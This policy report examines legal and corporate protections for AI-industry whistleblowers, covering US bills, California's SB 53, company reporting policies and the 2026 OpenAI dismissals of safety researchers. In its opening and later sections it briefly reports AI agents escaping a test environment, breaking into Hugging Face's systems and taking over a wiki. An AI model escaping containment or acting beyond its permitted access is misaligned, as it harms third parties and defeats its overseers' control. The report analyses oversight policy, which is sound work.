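In an incident that became public in July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a government body, and conclude that it is unclear whether current American law would protect her.

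### Three thresholds for a protected warning

The most common test is whether the worker reasonably believes that somebody has broken the law. California's section 1102.5 uses it for every industry, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive applies it to the AI Act. Workers and companies can look up the rule in question, and a judge doesn't need to decide how dangerous a model is. But the test helps little where there are few rules. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that legal work on frontier models could plausibly create serious risks to national security and public safety, and that the government ought to know about them.

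Bullock therefore prefers the test that already protects federal employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues also favour it, and say that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold cite similar protections outside government. Illinois protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith, and a federal law protects railway workers who report a "hazardous safety or security condition".

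SB 53 sets a higher threshold for dangers that break no law, protecting warnings about them only if they result from a catastrophic risk. A defender could say that a law about catastrophic risk should leave smaller dangers to other laws. A high threshold may also attract wider support. The Institute for Law & AI points out that even Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, both wary of regulation, reacted favourably to SB 53 when it was still a bill about "critical risks". Their reactions show that people can oppose heavy regulation and still want to protect whistleblowers, but not that they would accept a lower threshold.

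The main problem with the catastrophic threshold is that workers must predict how much harm will follow. An engineer may know that a test environment has a security flaw without knowing whether a model that escaped through it would hurt five people or five hundred. Earlier warnings are more useful, but it is harder for the worker to show that they meet the threshold.

### Leaks and bad-faith claims

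A law can lower the threshold for how serious a danger must be without changing who may receive a warning about it. SB 53 and the federal proposals do not protect reports to newspapers, so a lower threshold would protect more reports to managers and officials but none to the press. This responds to the concern that a lower threshold would encourage leaks, a version of which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised against the Right to Warn letter.

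Bad-faith claims are a more difficult problem. A worker who expects to lose her job for poor performance could report some vague danger first and then call her dismissal retaliation. A test based on breach of law would at least require her to point to a rule. The word "specific" should exclude general unease about AI, and a reasonable belief is harder to show than a sincere one. Even so, a company might have to spend considerable time and money defeating a weak claim.

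The danger test also leaves open how likely the harm must be. An engineer who thinks a test has a 1% chance of seriously hurting people may consider the danger substantial, while her employer does not. The federal bill gives no figure, so a court would have to decide.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging current and former AI employees from going to the federal government, including Congress.

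The bill would protect workers who report any of the following, or conduct that they reasonably believe falls under one of them:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system

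The second item is narrower than some of the bill's supporters suggest. Bullock, who calls the bill the "gold standard", says it protects workers who disclose information about a danger. Read literally, the item protects only reports that a company failed to respond to a danger. The first engineer to notice a danger may have no such failure to report, because nobody has yet had a chance to respond. A court could well read the clause more broadly, but the sponsors could remove the doubt with a few words.

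The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold for computing power and does not require that the worker's job involve managing risk. A worker could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress. Inside the company, she could tell a supervisor or someone else working for the employer who she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem.

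A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. The company could not use a contract to make her give up these rights or force her into arbitration.

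The bill would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, which the Seoul commitments do not do. It does not require companies to set up an internal reporting channel, which is also missing from the commitments, so that would be left to the companies or to state law.

Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) objected that lawmakers were empowering whistleblowers "rather than regulating the technology itself". This is a good argument against passing only a whistleblower law, but regulators also need information from inside companies, and California has combined whistleblower protection with regulation.

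The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to that committee's chairman in support. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary updated in June 2026, still lists the referral as the Senate bill's latest action.

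That June, Grassley and Coons tried to add nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment, SA 6115, among more than 200 filed on 24 June. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote rather than rejecting it. As of early December 2026, there is no known vote on it. Sayidali and colleagues credit this version with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them.

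### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a different approach in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft dated 2 June. The draft combined safety rules for frontier developers with a section on whistleblowers and a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

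The whistleblower section copies most of the Grassley bill, including whom it covers, who may receive reports and the remedies. Unlike that bill, it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law or regulations. Bullock calls the lack of effective whistleblower protections a serious defect, since state laws, including California's, already protect reports of lawbreaking. He adds that Trahan's office had signalled it might be willing to fix this.

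The draft may be less narrow than Bullock thinks. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal law on government employees, one of which contains the substantial and specific danger test. A court could conclude that the draft extends this test to private AI workers, or that the reference adds nothing for them because that law covers government staff. If the drafters wanted the broader test, a cross-reference was a risky way to include it.

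Without the broader test, the section could protect workers only after an incident has occurred. The draft requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an incident can qualify even if it causes no harm. If a model escaped and the company failed to report it, an employee could therefore report a violation of federal law, but might have had no protection for an earlier warning that could have prevented the escape.

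The ban on state laws made this more serious for Californians. The draft leaves unclear whether the ban covers SB 53's whistleblower chapter. If it does, risk staff could lose their protection for warnings about catastrophic dangers and gain only federal protection for reports of lawbreaking. Section 1102.5 would still apply, because the draft exempts laws of general applicability.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act, without the whistleblower section. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* called this odd, because the new bill would create a confidential incident-reporting mechanism open to any "member of the public". An employee could use it, but the bill would not protect her job if she did. The post also called the missing section the draft's best-thought-out provision, praising it for covering the whole industry, preventing waivers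 and having no expiry date. Bullock's criticism concerns a different aspect of the section, its limits on what workers can report.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By 4 December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted it among three serious frontier AI bills before Congress. None of the three was law or would override stronger state laws, so the threat to SB 53 had receded. The whistleblower section of the June draft had not become law either.

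### Gaps in the federal proposals

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal proposals but want Congress to fix three problems.

The proposals would stop a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but not from asking her to sign one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in a March report that workers who don't know an agreement is unenforceable may keep quiet anyway. The SEC treats imposing such an agreement as a violation even if it never silences anyone. SB 53 has a similar rule for covered employees.

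The proposals also leave out people companies do not pay. Academics and volunteers who test a model for weaknesses depend on access that its developer can withdraw. Sayidali and colleagues accept that companies can fairly cut someone off for breaking the terms of service, but worry that they could use the same terms to cut off a researcher who finds something inconvenient.

The last problem is that the Grassley bill may not protect equity. It forbids discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment", which might cover a company that cancels a former employee's shares or excludes her from a sale. But a court could decide that the value of shares in a private company is too speculative. Sayidali and colleagues would add one sentence saying explicitly that taking back equity is retaliation. This seems the easiest of the three changes to justify, because OpenAI used equity to pressure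 departing staff.

### One warning under five sets of rules

Suppose a company in San Francisco plans to test a new model's hacking skills tomorrow. An engineer discovers that the model may be able to escape its test environment and reach the internet. She has good reason to believe that it could then disable hospital computers and endanger hundreds of patients. She tells her manager, who decides to run the test anyway. She knows of no American law or company policy that the test would break.

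The table shows whether each set of rules would protect her from retaliation, or promise to let her make the report. In this example, the company is a large frontier developer under SB 53, has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, has adopted the four principles of the Right to Warn letter, and intends to sell the model in Europe. For the EU column, she works in one of the company's European offices under local law. The last column treats Grassley's bill as if Congress had passed it. The first four rows vary the person, and the last four vary the recipient.

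| Who warns whom | Seoul commitments | Letter's four principles | EU Code with the Directive | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk staff to a regulator | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Infrastructure engineer to a regulator | No | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Contractor to a regulator | No | No | Probably | No | Yes |
| Former employee to a regulator | No | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
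| Risk staff to a manager | No | Unclear | Unclear outside the official channel | Yes | Unclear for a first warning |
| Risk staff to the board | No | Yes | Unclear outside the official channel | Unclear | Unclear |
| Risk staff to an outside evaluator | No | Yes, if suitably independent and expert | No | No | Unclear if the company hired the evaluator, otherwise no |
| Risk staff to a newspaper | No | Yes, with limits on confidential information | Only if the danger is imminent or an earlier report failed | No | No |

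Every entry in the Seoul column is the same because the commitments promise staff nothing. Companies did promise to encourage third parties to report vulnerabilities, and a contractor or former employee might count as a third party, but that promise does not include protection from retaliation.

Protection under SB 53 depends most on the engineer's job. If she assesses risks, she is a covered employee. If she maintains the test environment, she could argue that containing the model is a way of managing risk, but her argument is much weaker if she only supplies the servers. SB 53 does not protect contractors and does not mention former employees. The federal bill covers all of these people. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks companies to protect current and former employees but does not mention contractors.

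The Directive also covers all four, but its cells read "probably" because the engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company is breaking the AI Act. Running the test despite her warning may breach the company's duty to reduce systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* supports her case, because its signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce such risks during development, before a model goes on the market. The Code itself adds little, since it lists protection from retaliation only as an example.

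Telling a manager is the natural first step, but only SB 53 clearly protects it in this case. For the reason given above, the federal bill may not protect the engineer's first warning unless the flaw could also let someone steal the model. The letter calls for a culture of open criticism but does not list managers among the recipients. The Directive protects internal reports, but a conversation with a manager may not count as one if she bypasses the company's official channel.

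The letter does list the board. SB 53 protects reports to a person with authority over the employee, and the federal bill adds other people "working for the employer" who can deal with the problem. An individual outside director might fit neither description. Under SB 53, the engineer could also use the company's anonymous channel, but the company only has to share reports with directors once a quarter, so they might not see this one before tomorrow's test.

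An outside expert evaluator might be best able to judge in a day whether the flaw is real. The letter would allow the engineer's report if the evaluator counted as "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". SB 53 does not, because an evaluator is neither a government authority nor a covered employee. The federal bill might, if the company had hired the evaluator and given it authority to investigate. Oddly, under that bill the engineer would have a better claim to protection if she went to an evaluator the company had hired than to a fully independent one.

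The Directive may let the engineer go straight to a newspaper, because a dangerous test tomorrow is a good example of imminent danger, though some countries allow this only as a last resort. The letter would also let her go public, within its limits on trade secrets and confidential information. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her if she did. That exclusion has some merit here, since an article describing the flaw before anyone had fixed it could help an attacker.

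Now suppose she expects the model to break into another company's systems, as in the Hugging Face incident, but has no reason to fear dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage. Both "yes" cells in the SB 53 column become "no", because the danger is no longer catastrophic. The federal bill could still protect her if the danger to public safety or national security was substantial and specific. Her position under the letter doesn't change, because it covers any "risk-related" concern. Her case in Europe becomes weaker, because systemic risks are large-scale ones.

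If the test also broke the company's published safety framework, risk staff could report that violation under SB 53 instead.

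## Whether companies built reporting channels without being required to

If AI companies would have built good reporting channels anyway, leaving them out of the Seoul commitments mattered little. Two companies had channels early. OpenAI now dates its anonymous Integrity Line to April 2024 rather than March, which is still before the summit. Anthropic promised anonymous reporting in September 2023 and announced less than a year later, in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it had put this in place.

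No AI law required either channel at the time, but the EU's Whistleblower Directive already required many companies to have one, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) counts OpenAI among the companies subject to it. Such a general duty does not guarantee a good channel. AIWI alleged in a July 2025 forum post, *Call on AI Companies*, that several AI companies' internal policies appeared to violate the Directive, but it did not name the companies.

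### What four companies reported about themselves

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies 16 mostly multiple-choice questions about whistleblowing. Its results cover five companies, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai, declined to answer. The table shows the main answers from the other four.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
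|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | No | No, but expected to share more soon | Yes, citing Google's code of conduct |
| Concerns covered | Lawbreaking, breaches of the safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to suppress concerns | Lawbreaking only | The same as OpenAI, plus misleading outsiders about AI | The same as Anthropic |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no technical protection specified | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection |
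| People protected from retaliation | Current employees and contractors | No answer | Also former employees, research partners, suppliers and people who help whistleblowers | The same as Anthropic |
| Deadlines | None | None | No answer | Acknowledgement in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 |
| Protection for reports to outsiders | "Full" | Regulators only | "Full" | "Full" |
| Contract clauses that could deter safety disclosures | Only on public disclosure | No answer | None | Only on public disclosure |

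All four companies reported that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without asking for approval. None reported a policy with concrete remedies, such as reinstatement or compensation, for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation.

xAI's answers were the weakest. If its policy covers only lawbreaking, it does not help an employee who thinks a legal release is dangerous. OpenAI did not list former employees among the people it protects, although another of its answers implied that they could still use some of its channels.

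These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders could check few of them. One they could check was OpenAI's claim of "full" protection for reports to outsiders, which was overstated. The question gave regulators, journalists and civil society groups as examples of outsiders, but OpenAI's added note and published policy mentioned only government agencies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave the same answer and may have overstated their protection as much.

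There is also some reason to doubt Google DeepMind's nearly perfect answers. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands ranked Google in the bottom three. That result concerns Google rather than its AI laboratory, so it does not strictly contradict the answers, but Google DeepMind cited Google's code of conduct as its own public policy.

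### What twelve companies wrote in their safety frameworks

The safety frameworks cover more companies than the survey does. They are also a better test of the argument that the Seoul drafters did not need to mention reporting channels because any system of internal accountability would include them. Companies wrote the frameworks to keep their Seoul promises and could decide for themselves what accountability required.

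Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, one of which was whether the company had a strong "speak-up culture". A score of 0% meant that the framework did not mention the subject, and 90% meant that it covered the subject in comprehensive detail. The scores were:

- 90%: Anthropic and G42
- 75%: Microsoft and xAI
- 25%: OpenAI
- 10%: Nvidia
- 0%: Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta and Naver

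Half of the frameworks had nothing on the subject. G42's score needs some caution, because SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. The criterion counts for less than 1% of a company's overall score, so a company can rank well overall without giving its staff any way to report a problem.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes from the same twelve companies' frameworks, and the quotations point the same way. METR found accountability measures in all twelve, but only five of the passages it quotes deal with whistleblowing or reports of noncompliance:

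- Anthropic lets staff report noncompliance anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer.
- OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework under a separate policy, and promises to investigate them.
- Microsoft lets employees use its existing channels, with "protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity".
- G42 gives a governance board the job of investigating reports of noncompliance.
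- xAI states that employees have whistleblower protections when they warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety.

Nvidia promises "consistent communication channels with employees", but these are meant to keep managers informed about technical advances and emerging concerns, not to handle complaints against the managers.

Twelve companies described how they would hold themselves accountable, and most did not mention a reporting channel. This is fairly strong evidence that a promise of internal accountability does not imply such a channel.

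A low framework score is weak evidence that a company had no reporting channel. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks and ignored every other document, which is why OpenAI did badly. Its framework refers to its whistleblowing policy but doesn't repeat that policy's ban on retaliation. Google DeepMind scored 0% on speaking up but gave some of the best answers in the Future of Life Institute's survey, while xAI scored 75% and gave the worst. Only Anthropic did well in both. A framework can leave out a channel that exists, or promise more than the company's internal policy provides.

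### The campaign to publish policies

Reading the internal policies would settle some of these contradictions, but in mid-2025 only one was public. On 30 July, AIWI launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with support from WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations. The signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo and Lawrence Lessig, who had both been involved in the Right to Warn letter.

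AIWI rated the transparency of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. All six had at least disclosed that they had a whistleblowing policy, which AIWI calls Level 0. Only OpenAI had reached Level 1, which requires a company to publish the policy itself so that outsiders can see whom it protects, what it covers and how the company handles reports.

Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy that December. Mistral had not published its policy as of that month, and in late January 2026 AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published theirs. AIWI evidently did not count Google's code of conduct as a whistleblowing policy, although Google DeepMind had cited it as one in the survey.

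Companies have little obvious reason to keep a whistleblowing policy secret, since, as AIWI points out, it describes procedures and legal guarantees rather than technology. The Future of Life Institute asked companies with private policies why they kept them private, and xAI gave no reason. Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would publish theirs, and neither replied.

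### OpenAI's policy of October 2024

OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) let staff take a concern to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the anonymous Integrity Line. It prohibited retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if it turned out to be unfounded, and employees who retaliated could lose their jobs. The policy also barred staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter and left everyone free to contact any government agency that enforces the law.

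The main weakness of OpenAI's reporting system was that it referred concerns about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, to the teams responsible for them. OpenAI did promise to investigate alleged misconduct, such as a breach of the law or the employee handbook, and sent some categories of report directly to the board's Audit Committee.

The tester whose company altered her result could probably have expected an investigation, because someone had broken the rules. But if the company had recorded her result correctly and decided to release the model anyway, this policy would have sent her objection back to the people releasing it.

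The policy met about half of the letter's second principle, an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The Integrity Line was anonymous and staff could go to regulators, but OpenAI decided which reports reached the board, and the policy did not mention an independent organisation. The policy also defined OpenAI's personnel as officers, employees and "extended workers", which left out former employees, whom the letter included.

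It offered little on the other three principles. It did not address non-disparagement agreements, though OpenAI had by then dropped them from its standard exit paperwork. It protected neither public criticism nor the disclosure of confidential information after other processes had failed. OpenAI still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason.

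AIWI and Transformer also objected to reports going through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company. If a tester reports that the company altered a safety test, the lawyer who receives the report has a duty to the company, not to the tester.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the company handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. The anonymous channel runs on software from an outside supplier, NAVEX. It appears to be open to research partners and outside evaluators as well as staff, which would make its coverage broader than SB 53's, although AIWI still wanted to confirm the exact scope.

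At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, who is also the company's chief science officer. If the tester worked there and thought someone had altered her result to speed up a release, her report could reach an executive with an interest in that release. Complaints about Kaplan go to the company's president. Anthropic had promised in its scaling policy to send such complaints to one or more board members. A president who sits on the board would satisfy that wording but would not be independent of management.

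Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to meeting the letter's first and third principles, but in its scaling policy rather than its whistleblowing policy. METR quotes Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop employees, former employees or job candidates from "publicly raising safety concerns". Any such clause must also let them disclose that it exists. If OpenAI had made this promise in 2023, it could not have used the exit agreements that caused the scandal in 2024.

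An employee who sees a danger that the scaling policy does not cover needs another way to report it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but describes only the scaling policy channel as anonymous.

These promises are also easy to change. They come from version 2.2 of the scaling policy, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues report that the new version removed the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally, and that Anthropic published a long explanation. Anthropic could withdraw a promise about employees' contracts just as it withdrew this one, its most important safety promise.

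### How much came before the law

OpenAI published its first policy almost a year before California's governor signed SB 53, so it was not responding to that law. But in the five months before publication, it had come under pressure from press reports about its exit agreements, a complaint to the SEC and letters from members of Congress.

Anthropic is the better example of a voluntary choice. Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that he welcomed its decision to publish its whistleblowing policy without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. This seems slightly generous, because Anthropic published in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 began to require an anonymous channel and a notice to staff about their rights. It had also signed the EU Code of Practice, which gives publishing the policy online as an example of good practice. Neither required Anthropic to publish, but it would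 soon have needed to put something in writing for its staff anyway.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) appeared on 12 January, in the same month that SB 53 took effect. It is 13 pages long, names the Act and links to the Attorney General's hotline. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived.

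The biggest improvement is a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This is much broader than SB 53 requires, because the danger does not have to be catastrophic and the employee's job does not have to involve managing risk. If the tester worked at OpenAI and objected to a lawful release, the compliance team would now review her concern with experts and could take it to senior leadership or the board's safety committee.

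OpenAI promises less to an employee who raises a safety concern than to one who reports misconduct. Its policy describes the review of a safety concern as "not considered a formal investigation", and the compliance team may conclude that the right people have already made the decision. AIWI praised the policy's new deadlines, but these appear in the section on misconduct, where OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the employee when the review is over.

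According to AIWI, the policy also omits several SB 53 requirements, including monthly updates to the whistleblower and quarterly reports to officers and directors. OpenAI may meet these requirements without mentioning them in the policy, but its staff would then have to read the statute to find out what they are entitled to.

The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. This lobbying is harder to interpret. Companies that intended to provide equivalent protection anyway would have had less reason to object, but a company can support internal channels and still not want a court to supervise them, and the bills contained much else that a company might dislike. Transformer describes a more mixed record, in which Anthropic eventually backed SB 1047 while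 criticising its whistleblower provisions, then openly supported SB 53. No individual AI company overtly opposed SB 53.

On this evidence, at least two companies would have had an anonymous hotline without any AI law, but it is much less clear that they would have published good policies. The most useful changes, such as OpenAI's category for safety concerns, came after a scandal or around the time a law took effect, and companies that faced less pressure have published little.

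### Figures on use and outcomes

Even a good policy can fail in practice, for instance if managers ignore it or investigators lack the expertise to understand a technical complaint. AIWI therefore asks companies to go beyond publishing their policies and reach Level 2, which means publishing evidence of how well their channels work. This could include:

- how many reports the company received and resolved
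- how many whistleblowers complained of retaliation, and how many left the company afterwards
- what share of reports were anonymous, and how that changed over time
- whether staff know about the channel and trust it, according to anonymous surveys

The numbers would need careful interpretation. For example, a rising share of anonymous reports could mean that staff trust the anonymous line more, or that they are more afraid to give their names.

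None of the six companies had reached Level 2 when AIWI last rated them. Anthropic has come closest. In its scaling policy, it promised to release information periodically about internal reports of noncompliance, and it has informally given METR some information about how staff use the channel. Its December 2025 policy adds a commitment to internal and external reviews. AIWI wrote that regular reports on use and outcomes would make Anthropic the first AI company to reach Level 2. Publishing such figures is common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

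A published policy also may not give workers rights they can enforce. AIWI warns that American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time, and that standard at-will disclaimers may override a promise in an internal policy. If OpenAI broke its own ban on retaliation, a dismissed employee might still have to show that a statute protected her report.

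### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former workers at frontier AI companies, including contractors, and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. In its anonymous survey, one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected that using an official channel would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone attended training on internal whistleblowing.

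AIWI does not give the number of people it interviewed or surveyed, and workers who talk to a whistleblower support group may be more suspicious of their employers than their colleagues are. The findings show that some staff don't know or trust the channels, but not how many. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* also acknowledged that, from conversations with insiders, at least one company's system seemed "okay".

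The fear of subtle punishment fits what Beth Barnes of METR wrote about informal pressure at AI companies. A better policy can only partly solve this problem. OpenAI's 2026 policy defines retaliation to include deliberately isolating someone who raised a concern, which goes further than a ban on dismissal. But an employee who stops getting invitations to important meetings may never be able to prove why.

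Data from other industries suggest that staff have some reason to be careful about reporting internally. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that about 75% of whistleblower award recipients had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the agency documented. The second figure does not show that internal channels are unusually dangerous, since most whistleblowers start there and an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about. But the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, particularly those run by a company's lawyers. The US Supreme Court has also ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company and not to the SEC.

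If the Seoul commitments had included a promise to open reporting channels but no promise not to retaliate, they could have encouraged workers to identify themselves to their employers without protecting them.

In a separate review, AIWI examined six publicly named whistleblowers in the AI industry. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and each case led to some change at the company. The sample leaves out workers whose companies fixed the problem quietly, so it can't show how often internal channels fail.

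## The 2026 OpenAI dismissals as a test of the protections

By autumn 2026, OpenAI had an anonymous hotline, a written ban on retaliation and a policy on safety concerns that was broader than California's SB 53 required. The state's whistleblower rules had applied for nine months. Around 1 October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Within days, a member of Congress said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers.

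### What OpenAI and the researchers say

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". They allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which OpenAI did not name. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

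On 8 October the researchers published a letter denying misconduct. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Each of them described a different situation:

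- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports his account that OpenAI objected to the way he communicated with METR but gave him no details. He said that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
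- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported this within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI called the violations a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain what each researcher had done.

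The two sides may disagree more about what the rules allowed than about what happened. Korbak accepts that he talked to METR, and Wang accepts that she opened the email. To judge whether either broke a rule, outsiders would need to know what Korbak passed on, what his instructions were, and what OpenAI thinks Wang did with the email. The report about infrastructure could support either side. A company has good reason to guard such details because they could help an attacker, but an evaluator investigating how agents escaped from a test environment might well need some of them.

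OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for not publishing its evidence, but its remaining safety staff need to know which conversations with evaluators could get them fired. The researchers wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The researchers are not neutral, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that would confirm their claim. Still, the fear would be understandable if colleagues know no more than the public does.

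### Bullock's reading of the law

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI declined to take a firm view of the firings because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. In a post that Nolan quotes in full, he wrote that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. SB 53's list of recipients fits this reading, since it does not include outside evaluators.

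Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought they "probably shouldn't be" protected. He did not think this settled whether OpenAI had been right to fire anyone.

His post does not explain why the law should exclude such organisations, but one likely reason is the concern about trade secrets in his earlier work with Arnold. SB 53's safeguards for confidential reports bind state officials, not private groups. A law that included them would also have to define an AI safety organisation, or an employee could send confidential files to almost anyone who claimed to be one.

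On the other hand, METR's staff might understand a technical warning much faster than the staff of a state hotline. OpenAI had already given METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, six days of access after the Hugging Face incident. A narrower rule could protect only what employees tell an evaluator their own company has engaged, and only on the subject it was engaged to examine. That would help Korbak if his account is right, but it would not protect someone who sent details of the company's infrastructure to an unconnected group.

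Whistleblower law may be a poor fit for these cases. By their own accounts, Korbak and Balesni were doing their jobs when they talked to outsiders, and Wang was reporting her own mistake. None of this is obviously a report of danger or lawbreaking to a recipient listed in SB 53. To use the Act, one of them would probably have to identify a separate report, such as a warning to a manager about a catastrophic risk, and show that it contributed to the dismissal. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Even if he is right, that would not be enough by itself, because the Act protects particular reports and not a general commitment to safety.

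### The case against relying on the company's word

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) see the dismissals as evidence that voluntary oversight does not work. Between them, they have worked inside a frontier AI lab and helped AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral either.

Much of their argument depends on the order of events. On 12 September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 29 September, OpenAI president Greg Brockman signed a White House accord that includes a commitment to outside audits. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed the researchers, reportedly for sharing information with evaluators.

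They also argue that OpenAI's record on disclosure gives the public little reason to trust its explanation. The company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI's agents also took over a German-language wiki, and the company did not reveal this until outside researchers found out. Turner, Scorah and Koch say OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, and Nolan writes that it reportedly knew about the wiki for months. Altman conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

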